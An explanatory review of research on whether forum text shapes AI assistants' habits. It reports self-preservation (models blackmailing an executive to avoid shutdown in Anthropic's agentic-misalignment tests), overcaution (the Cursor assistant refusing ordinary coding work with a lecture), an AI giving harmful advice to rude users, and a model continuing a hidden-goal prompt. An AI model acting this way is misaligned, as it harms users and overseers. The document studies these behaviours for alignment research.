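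| Variant | Training text | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | None added | 3.33 | 3.07 |
| Business Advisor | Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Technical Communicator | Stack Exchange, GitHub | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Inventive Technologist | Hacker News, GitHub | 2.91 | 3.11 |
| Legal Analyst | Court opinions | 2.96 | 2.86 |

The Technical Communicator comes closest to the popular theory about Stack Overflow. Wang and colleagues attribute its low agreeableness to the way people on technical forums correct one another, with remarks such as "You have a syntax error". They point to the frequent use of "I" and "you" in its training text and to the large swings between positive and negative sentences.

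But the Business Advisor was as agreeable as the original model, even though its text also included Stack Exchange, used personal pronouns slightly more often, and varied nearly as much in sentiment. The Legal Analyst, which was trained on no forum text, was the least agreeable of all.

These differences are probably too small to interpret. The questionnaire has about 1,000 items, so each trait has about 200 if the items are evenly divided. The Technical Communicator scored 0.19 lower than the original on agreeableness. Given how widely the answers varied, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

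The variants' answers may have depended little on the content of the questions, which would not be surprising because Llama-3-8B is a base model. A model that chose at random among five options would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. All 55 scores for the variants lie between 2.75 and 3.46, with standard deviations between 1.07 and 1.58.

The variants may also have been trained on different amounts of text. Wang and colleagues say they kept the variants equal by taking about 68.6 million tokens from each part of the Pile. But if they used the full sample from every part, the Business Advisor got three times as much text as the Legal Analyst.

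The paper also claims a causal link between commands in the training text and extraversion, which includes assertiveness, but its own data don't support this. Across the 11 variants, the correlation between the share of sentences that are commands and the extraversion score is −0.32, so variants trained on more commands were, if anything, less extraverted. The variant with by far the most commands, trained partly on mathematics exercises, scored only 2.99, and leaving it out changes the correlation to −0.37. With so few variants, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.6 in either direction to be clearly more than chance.

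Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that commands were the cause, because court opinions and maths exercises differ in almost every other way. The questionnaire also relies on a model's ratings of descriptions of itself, so it could have missed the effect if the commands had made a variant's writing more assertive.

### What can a personality questionnaire show?

After a model is trained on a community's text, its answers to a questionnaire sometimes reflect that text. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained copies of Llama 3 on tweets from six communities concerned with diet and body image, then gave each copy a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The copy trained on a pro-anorexia community gave the riskiest answers, and the one trained on critics of diet culture gave the least risky.

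The questionnaire picked up what the communities believed, which is easier to detect than how they treated one another. The comparison was also uneven, because the pro-anorexia community supplied 10,000 tweets and the critics only 2,900.

The answers may not predict how a model behaves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that people notice in assistants, such as excessive refusals and unwanted disclaimers, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. He then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

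The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14, although people agreed relatively well about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6's answers made it seem far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the uncertainty range included zero. The correlation with the number of words in a model's replies was only 0.12. Counting the words in an assistant's replies is therefore a better way to find out whether it is terse than asking it.

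Post-training may be part of the reason. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), post-trained models describe themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than base models do, but these descriptions don't match their behavior in tests of honesty, risk-taking and flattery. Developers may have taught the models to describe a good assistant without making them act like one.

Xing and colleagues argue that TRAIT avoids the problem because its questions are about decisions in concrete situations. That aim is reasonable, but choosing an option from a list still isn't the same as answering a user. Contreras found that direct questions and questions about situations produced unrelated rankings of the models.

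Using another AI model to rate replies can also mislead. For a trait that covers engaging with and adapting to users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by AI judges, but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who relied on AI judges alone might wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

Contreras compared different models, not the same model before and after training, so a community's text could still change a model's self-description and its behavior together. Researchers can find out whether it does only by looking at what the model writes to users.

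### How much of one community does a model pick up?

In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant on replies from the ten largest of 112 subreddits, naming the community at the start of each example. When they asked it to write for one of the ten, a classifier using only the words in its output identified the right one with a score of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Some of this success probably came from the subreddits' different topics.

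The model picked up Reddit's general tone more readily. Before training, the mix of positive and negative sentiment in its replies differed from that in real comments by 0.30, on a scale where zero means identical. Training on all the communities together, without subreddit labels, reduced the difference to 0.09. Training with labels reduced it to 0.07, which is only slightly lower. A model may therefore learn Reddit's overall tone without learning much about how any particular subreddit sounds.

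Models also have trouble recognising what a particular community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Language models given only instructions scored at most 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained on the communities' comments reached 0.74. Pretraining on the web evidently doesn't give a model a reliable sense of every forum's norms, though it could still pick up a habit without recognising who approves of it.

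### Which features of a text change a model's judgement?

When researchers train a model on a whole community's text, they can't tell which features of the text affected it. Brazilek and Dunn avoided this problem by training on matched passages about animals that differ in one feature at a time. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

They tested the trained models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The score is the average log-probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than after training on passages without it.

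| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.19 | +0.01 (unclear) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | +0.17 | +0.04 (unclear) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.16 | +0.04 (unclear) |
| Narrative structure | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Events happening now | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Hedging | −0.14 | −0.10 |

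A difference of 0.19 is substantial, since for two answers of ten tokens each it would multiply the odds in favour of the first by nearly seven. Writing in the first person instead of the third had no clear effect in either model.

Before they used answers with matched vocabulary, the researchers measured how well each trained model predicted text about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to matter on that measure too, but the effects nearly disappeared once the researchers matched the number of welfare words in the training passages. A model trained on a forum could likewise get better at predicting the forum's posts just by learning its jargon.

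As in the Twitter experiment, the training itself changed the models. Llama's score fell from 0.77 before training to 0.69 with confident passages and 0.50 with tentative ones. Both kinds of writing therefore weakened Llama's existing preference for animal welfare, but confident writing weakened it less.

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts one. That explanation fits moral vocabulary better than it fits certainty, which had the largest effect on Llama. In one of their examples of certainty, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft. The example includes no view about how anyone should treat the animal.

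Sentence structure could explain some of the result. The researchers acknowledge that the answers favouring animal welfare used slightly more plain statements, while the alternatives made more concessions. Training on confident passages may have made plain statements more likely. In that case, Llama's preferred answer changed because it learned a style of writing rather than an opinion.

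## Which learned traits survive the training that produces an assistant?

A habit that a base model learns from a forum matters to users only if it survives post-training, and it is hard to predict which habits will. In the 4chan experiment, for example, the model trained on abusive posts was less toxic after preference training than the model trained without them. Researchers also disagree about whether post-training mostly selects among characters the model has already learned or creates new habits.

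### Does post-training choose a character or build one?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call their answer the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems in stories. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines its personality. They compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters.

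On this account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, which would explain why training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in general. When researchers change only the prompts, so that the user asks for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. By the same reasoning, training on curt answers might make an assistant impatient, but might not if the users had asked for brevity.

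Characters learned in pretraining sometimes appear in an assistant's answers. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors", as if it were human. In another test, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is a cliché of stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it. But because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the test shows that the model could still produce the cliché, not that the cliché affects ordinary conversations.

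The rival view is that post-training builds habits that no character in the training text had. Reinforcement learning can do this in other programs, some of which learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing a human game. For language models, Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining text, but small models in another seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. OpenAI's goblins also fit this view better, since a reward signal encouraged them.

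When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself, a habit that would be hard to find in any person. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two ideas of the Assistant, as someone who says no to trick questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. Post-training could also have taught it to answer "No" to questions of that form.

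Both views could also be partly right. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The model would have learned the characters from its training text, but the reward would have taught it to switch between them.

If post-training selects a character, a forum habit should survive when it suits the kind of character developers reward. But if post-training builds habits, an assistant could behave like a forum regular without having learned the behaviour from one.

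### Which human roles are close to the Assistant?

If the Assistant is a refined version of a character from pretraining, it should resemble some human roles more than others in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a consultant, and collected up to 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role, much as researchers do to make a persona vector, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers as the Assistant.

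The roles differed most along a direction from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. In all three models, the Assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for all the roles. This axis pointed in roughly the same direction.

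The table lists the five roles and traits closest to the Assistant in each model, and the five most distant traits.

| Model | Closest roles | Closest traits | Most distant traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized |
| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
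| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

A sarcastic, petty forum regular would be far from Llama's Assistant persona. A moderator is close to Qwen's, but Qwen may have played a panel chair rather than a forum moderator who closes beginners' questions.

Closeness alone doesn't show that the Assistant came from these roles, because post-training could have built a new character that happens to resemble a consultant. Lu and colleagues therefore examined base models. When the base version of Gemma processed answers written by the finished version, the roles differed along nearly the same directions as in the finished version. This shows that the base model already distinguished the roles, though in text from a post-trained model.

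Lu and colleagues' steering test is more informative. They pushed the activations of two base models towards the Assistant's end of the axis and had the models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "My job is to". With this steering, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. They conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

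The other characters remain in the model. According to the paper, post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. Since coding kept the models close to the Assistant, a coding assistant that scolds beginners has probably not drifted into another character.

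Post-training also strengthens some learned associations more than others. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told seven small open models, both before and after post-training, to answer as particular kinds of people. Changing one attribute of the person, such as their tolerance for risk, generally moved the answers in the same direction before and after post-training. But in Olmo 3, the first stage of post-training strengthened 157 of the 171 effects measured and weakened the effects of gender. The researchers assigned these characters, so the Assistant's own traits may change differently.

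### Can an assistant pick up habits from stories about people?

Researchers can test which characters influence the Assistant by giving a character an unusual habit, training a model on text about that character, and checking whether the Assistant adopts the habit. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) did this with short synthetic stories about humans.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice about everyday matters such as planning a trip. In 5,900 of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant writes it.

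The researchers then tested the Assistant in ordinary chats unrelated to stories. Another model played a user seeking advice on 12 new problems in areas such as medicine, coding and home safety. In half the chats, the user insulted the Assistant partway through. In one example, the Assistant gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user was rude, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

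| Training | Harmful advice to rude users | Harmful advice to polite users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0.9% | 0% |
| 5,900 harmless stories and 100 with harmful advice | 16% | 0% |

The rates for trained models come from four training runs, with 720 chats of each kind per run, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The model had learned both the habit and the condition for it from fewer than 2% of the stories. A test with scripted user messages gave similar results.

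The pattern also appeared in a second model, Kimi-K2.6, but less clearly, because Kimi sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even without this training. The researchers read some of those chats and found that the model abandoned its safe advice because it treated the insult as a rejection. This looks more like sycophancy than revenge, although the two are easily confused.

In a second experiment, the characters gave equally good advice about spreadsheets in every story, and only their body language suggested whether they liked or disliked the work. In one story, a helper's fingers pause as if the air had thickened. The researchers trained Kimi on 4,000 stories of each kind and then asked the Assistant to choose between pairs of tasks.

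| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The Assistant expressed a character's unspoken attitude as a stated choice. A liking for spreadsheets also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned. A model might similarly infer from forum answers that experts dislike helping beginners, even if the answers are correct and polite. But forum posts have no narrator to describe an expert's gestures, so the model would have much less evidence for that attitude.

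### The bees and the crows

The researchers next asked which characters have the most influence. They wrote 4,000 stories about helpful, polite people and 4,000 about dismissive, unhelpful ones. In half of each set, someone tells the character not to do something. The helpful character then starts talking about bees, and the dismissive character about crows.

An assistant wouldn't normally mention bees when a user says "don't edit my draft", so the animal it mentions shows which set of stories the habit came from. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

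After training, Kimi's Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of test chats and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect. They found it with all five kinds of character they compared with the helpful one, including a sarcastic person who helps and a polite person who needs help. The gap was smallest with the polite person who needs help, whose habit was adopted in about 20% of chats, compared with about 30% for the helper's. Both manner and role therefore seem to matter.

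The model had also learned the dismissive character's habit. When the researchers instructed the Assistant to be dismissive, it talked about that character's animal more often than about the helpful character's. So a model may keep a forum regular's habits after post-training even if it doesn't show them by default, and a user who asks for a sarcastic tone may also bring out other habits of the sarcastic regulars it learned from.

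The researchers then used the effect to learn something about the Assistant that isn't apparent from its conversations. They wrote stories with a blank for a university's name and filled it with either an elite university, such as MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. The name appeared only on objects such as cups and sweatshirts, so the two sets of characters were otherwise identical. This wasn't possible when the characters differed in helpfulness.

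Two groups of characters, elite graduates and others, responded differently when the person asking for help said they were confused. One group mentioned otters and the other mentioned octopuses. GPT-4.1's Assistant adopted the elite graduates' habit 49.6% of the time and the other group's habit 21.7% of the time. The Assistant may resemble elite graduates only because it is a technical expert, or representing it as an elite graduate may have helped the model do well in post-training.

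University names also affected the Assistant's opinions, but the evidence is less clear. In another set of stories, characters argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. When characters from elite universities argued for future generations, 54.8% of the Assistant's answers to open questions favoured future generations, compared with 21.1% when those characters argued for people alive today. When universities were assigned at random, the figure was 27.5%.

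In a second test, the Assistant chose between fictional charities. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time. After training on stories that assigned universities at random, so that both positions had defenders from elite and non-elite universities, it chose that charity 69.2% of the time. The stories themselves therefore changed this choice far more than the universities did.

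### What would this mean for a forum?

If forum posts affect a model the way these short synthetic stories do, a patient member who explains things clearly may shape the default Assistant more than a scornful regular does. No one has tested this with forum threads.

The experiment also measured whether the Assistant picked up a character's talk about animals, not whether it became dismissive. The habits most likely to spread may be those of people who already resemble the Assistant. Suppose a courteous, knowledgeable member, before answering any beginner, asks for proof that they have tried to solve the problem. The Assistant could adopt this gatekeeping more readily than open insults. It could also learn to be patient only until a user becomes rude, as in the first experiment.

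Real forums differ from the stories in ways that could weaken or reverse the effect. The two kinds of character appeared equally often in the stories, but scornful replies might greatly outnumber patient ones on some forums. The stories also made up all of the extra training, whereas forum posts are mixed with other text in a corpus. When the researchers trained a base model on the competing characters mixed with text like that used in pretraining, the habits transferred much less.

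The order of training also matters. Most of these experiments trained assistants that had already been post-trained, so they didn't test whether the new habits would survive post-training. The researchers also found the affinity effect in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but they used example dialogues rather than post-training to bring out its helpful and dismissive characters.

### Do the stories contradict the persona selection model?

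*Story Imprinting* says its results may conflict with the persona selection model. According to that model, training changes the Assistant by providing evidence about what kind of character it is. But training on a story about two people in an office is at most evidence that the Assistant writes stories when asked, and people who write about vengeful helpers aren't usually vengeful themselves.

The habits are also too arbitrary to suggest a familiar character. Training on insecure code might bring out a malicious persona learned in pretraining, but the model is unlikely to have learned a persona that is helpful in every way except that it talks about bees when told not to do something.

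The researchers instead describe the effect as matching between internal states. During training, the model learns that a helpful character responds to "don't" by talking about bees. When a user says "don't" to the Assistant, the model's activations are similar enough to produce the same response. If the character in training is dismissive, the activations are less similar, so the response is weaker. This explains the affinity effect without assuming that the model infers who the Assistant is, but the researchers based the similarity on behaviour and didn't measure it in the activations.

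The two accounts agree on a good deal. Both hold that the model uses some of the same representations for people and for the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can refine a character as well as select one. *Story Imprinting* mainly challenges the idea that a trait must arrive as part of a believable personality. If the Assistant can acquire a single habit without the rest of a personality, a model could pick up one mannerism from a forum without otherwise becoming like its members.

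### Does pretraining text still matter after post-training?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of text about AI last through post-training. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned hostile non-human characters, about 9% of the text, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science-fiction scenes. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

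The researchers then gave each model the role of an AI assistant, described situations to it, and offered it a good and a bad course of action. In one situation, the model was designing a successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The first set of questions came from articles and the second from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set, but the researchers wrote none for the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

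| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row comes from something close to a removal test. Removing text about AI made bad choices less common but far from rare, so the model must also have learned them from the remaining text. Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than removing bad examples did.

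All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra text about well-behaved AI. Most of the difference between them remained after post-training, though it shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

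The bad examples had a less lasting effect. After post-training, the model with extra text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, much as the 4chan model had. But when the researchers added such text only near the end of base-model training, the harm could survive post-training. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of training achieved most of the improvement from including them throughout, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

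These results make it more plausible that habits from a forum could survive post-training, but they don't show that this happens. The synthetic documents described AI systems, often in nearly the same situations as the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each article question. A forum that supplied 1% of a corpus would not contain anything so concentrated. The researchers also trained only one model of each main kind, used no reinforcement learning, and measured choices between two written options rather than how the models treated users.

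### Where did Claude's blackmail come from?

In May 2026, Anthropic traced a trait of its assistant, Claude, to a kind of internet text. The trait had appeared in experiments that Anthropic described in *Agentic misalignment*. Claude played an AI called Alex that managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon.

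Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, so the behaviour wasn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. The researchers had deliberately removed other ways for the AI to protect its goal, for instance by making the executive's superiors unreachable.

Anthropic said on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). According to Futurism's *Blame Game*, the company added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Anthropic was making two claims about the blackmail's origin, that it came from pretraining and that it came from text about evil AI in particular.

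*Teaching Claude why*, a summary of Anthropic's research, offers some evidence that bad behaviour can survive post-training. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, and bad behaviour in tests declined slightly and then levelled off. This suggests that the behaviour was there before post-training, which failed to remove it. At the time, nearly all of the company's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, not tasks in which the model used tools such as email.

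*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when post-training hasn't covered a situation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI wasn't called Claude. This suggests that the safety training had become partly attached to the name, and that without the name the model fell back on other ideas of how an AI behaves.

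If this is right, a forum habit is more likely to survive in situations that post-training rarely covers. Beginners often ask questions in chats, so developers have plenty of chances to train an assistant not to scold them there. Developers may have had fewer chances to remove the habit from an assistant that works inside a code editor.

The evidence doesn't rule out every cause in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, but they used tasks designed to make the model harmless. Reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as coding, could have encouraged a model to pursue its goals by any available means.

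The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they didn't retrain it without such fiction or trace the blackmail to particular documents. They trained a model on new stories about admirable AI characters, which made it behave better. The explanation is therefore plausible, since stories about AI can affect the behaviour, but the new stories could have helped even if science fiction hadn't caused the problem.

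*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something helps bring it about. In the comments, the post's author gives two other explanations that fit the results. The model may have learned from stories of humans blackmailing one another and taken the role of the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Another commenter considers Anthropic's evidence useful though inconclusive, but suspects that the contrived plot also played a large part, since the affair had no purpose in the story unless someone used it.

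Other research supports a role for both stories about AI and stories about humans. Removing text about AI made the models in *Alignment Pretraining* choose fewer bad actions. But in preliminary experiments, *Story Imprinting* found that stories about AI characters did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. Grosse and colleagues looked for the passages that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down, and of the top two, one was about a computer and the other about a human.

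Anthropic has much better evidence that new training stopped the blackmail. In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well and took far less text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

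The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, and Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Lessons in ethical reasoning could prevent blackmail regardless of whether the model had learned it from films about killer robots, crime novels or the rewards it received in training.

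## Do gatekeeping, lecturing and terseness come from forums?

Anthropic could investigate the blackmail by retraining models and seeing what changed, but almost no one has run comparable experiments on gatekeeping, lecturing and terseness, the habits that users most often blame on forums. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of how forum members behave and how assistants behave.

### How often do Stack Overflow's members turn beginners away?

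Stack Overflow's founders meant to treat beginners better than older forums did. In Joel on Software's *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams*, co-founder Joel Spolsky recalls an older discussion group for C programmers, whose regulars were bored with students asking the same questions every September and told people not to ask anything that had been asked before. That left only questions too obscure for most programmers, and the group languished. Spolsky and his co-founder decided that no question would be too basic for Stack Overflow, as long as the person asking had done some research first.

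That condition is a mild form of gatekeeping, and many beginners met a harsher one. Stack Overflow (2018) admitted that too many people, especially newer coders, found the site hostile or elitist. The company blamed itself for training users to point out mistakes without showing newcomers how to avoid them. In a survey for *How to Ask for Technical Help?* (2017), most respondents who added a general comment about the site complained about its "toxicity", and one worried particularly about rudeness towards students.

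Stack Overflow then tried to measure the problem by having 525 moderators and other users rate about 40,000 comments as fine, unwelcoming or abusive (*Welcome Wagon*, 2018). Its examples of unwelcoming comments, pieced together from real ones, included "Here nobody codes for you; read the docs and then show us." Two of the company's developers, Punyon and Montrose, compared these ratings with the number of flagged comments that moderators had removed (*The Unfriendly Robot*, 2020). They also trained a classifier to flag comments that users had missed.

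| Who judged the comments | Share judged unfriendly |
|---|---|
| Moderators, checking users' flags | 0.105% |
| Moderators, checking flags from users and the classifier | 0.78% |
| Median rater from outside the company | 3.5% |
| Median employee | 6.5% |

The highest figure is about 60 times the lowest. People who visit the site to solve a problem may not bother to flag a rude comment, while the raters were told to look for unfriendliness. The raters also disagreed with one another far more than social scientists usually accept. The classifier was trained on earlier flags, so it could miss kinds of unfriendliness that users had never reported.

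The worked example in the opening section assumed that 5% of a forum's posts contain gatekeeping, so the forum supplied 17% of the gatekeeping documents in the corpus. If the rate were 0.78% and nothing else changed, the forum would supply only about 3%. But less of the rest of the corpus would also count as gatekeeping under a stricter standard. The company rated only its own comments, so we can't tell from its figures whether Stack Overflow is less friendly than other websites.

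Members can also turn people away by closing their questions, for example as vague, off-topic or duplicate. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021) reports that closed questions made up less than 4% of a very large dataset. In a smaller sample of 1,239 questions about cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity Discussions in Stack Overflow* (2022) found that members had closed about 8%, while about a third had no answer. Both closure figures may be too low, because the public data leaves out closed questions that the site later deleted. Still, a beginner was more likely to get no reply than to have a question closed.

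The surveys of unfriendliness covered comments, which members post underneath questions and answers. The researchers who turned Stack Exchange votes into preference data, or its posts into example answers, used the answers instead. Votes on answers may favour politeness: *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which positive sentiment contributed to upvotes and negative sentiment to downvotes. Stack Overflow's put-downs are therefore more likely to reach a model through pretraining text than through votes or example answers. Moderators also delete some of the worst put-downs before anyone can collect them.

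### The Cursor refusal

No published study seems to have measured how often assistants gatekeep, so the evidence that they do comes mostly from individual incidents. The best known is the Cursor refusal of March 2025.

The user, janswist, was an experienced developer on a free trial of Cursor who had never made a game. When he asked for code to make a racing car's skid marks fade, the assistant replied, "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work." It advised him to develop the logic himself so he could understand and maintain it, and added that writing code for others can make them dependent and reduce their opportunities to learn. According to Futurism, he kept telling it to continue and got much the same answer.

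Ars Technica compared the refusal with the way experienced programmers on Stack Overflow push newcomers to find their own solutions. Many readers made similar connections. One commenter on Shilov's *AI tool tells user to learn coding*, a Tom's Hardware report, wrote that forums are full of students who ask others to solve their problems and get replies like this. Another blamed the "caustic jabs" on sites like Reddit.

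Shilov suggested two other explanations. Cursor might have programmed the refusal as a limit on trial accounts, or the model might have made an error. On janswist's thread, other users said they had never seen such a reply. One of them, who had three files of more than 1,500 lines each, wondered whether janswist had written rules for the assistant that it had interpreted too broadly.

After the story had reached the news, the reply in the company's voice blamed the mode that janswist had used. In that mode, called Quick Question, the model (then Claude 3.5 Sonnet) can't write code. When he asked it to keep generating code, it apparently ended up telling him to do it himself. janswist agreed that he had used the wrong feature.

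This explanation fits the other details. Repeating the request wouldn't help if he stayed in the same mode, and people using other features wouldn't be expected to see the refusal. A controlled test would be to send the same request with Quick Question on and off.

However, a ban on writing code doesn't explain why the model talked about learning, since it could have said that this feature only answers questions. A forum might have influenced its choice of excuse, but the excuse is closer to a teacher's reasoning than to the company's examples of unwelcoming comments. In those examples, people complain that the question is trivial or that helpers have to guess what is wrong, whereas the assistant's excuse was about what the user would learn. Claude could have picked up that reasoning from textbooks, tutoring sites or universities' rules on doing one's own work, as well as from patient forum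 members. That would fit the *Story Imprinting* experiments, in which the Assistant was more likely to adopt the habits of helpful characters.

The partial resemblance therefore gives the forum theory some support. Claude's training data probably includes Stack Overflow posts, because the site is on the public web, but this is undocumented, and the site's known licensing deals were with Google and OpenAI, not Anthropic. No one has estimated the influence of those posts on this reply or retrained Claude without them. A much easier experiment would be to add a sentence to the hidden instructions explaining why the feature doesn't write code. If the lecture disappeared, the model had probably been supplying a reason because the instructions gave none.

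### Does lecturing come from Reddit?

People blame Reddit for assistants that moralise, flatter or sound like therapists. In the blog post *AI Sycophancy Was Distilled From Reddit Millennial Safetyism*, futurecitizen blames it for an agreeable manner that borrows the language of therapy and human resources departments. The post supports this claim with statements from OpenAI and Reddit about their partnership and with tables describing Reddit's users.

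The partnership is at most evidence that forum posts were in the training data, not that they caused these traits. Users were also complaining about preachy chatbots before the two companies announced the partnership in May 2024, although earlier models may have learned from Reddit posts that developers had collected without a licence.

The tables are even weaker evidence. According to one, 90% of Reddit's users only read, 9% vote and occasionally comment, and 1% create posts, so the average visitor's age is little help in working out who wrote the text. The figures also don't show that most visitors are millennials, because people aged 25 to 44 make up about 47% of users, and the youngest of them belong to the next generation.

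People also use the theory to explain opposite traits. The Tom's Hardware reader thought Reddit had made assistants caustic, while futurecitizen thinks it made them too nice. Reddit is large enough to contain plenty of both, so its presence in the training data can't explain why an assistant ended up with one manner and not the other. No published study seems to have compared how often people lecture on Reddit and elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues did measure what gets upvotes there. Humour and concision were among the qualities popular in every community they sampled from 2016, and neither is typical of lecturing.

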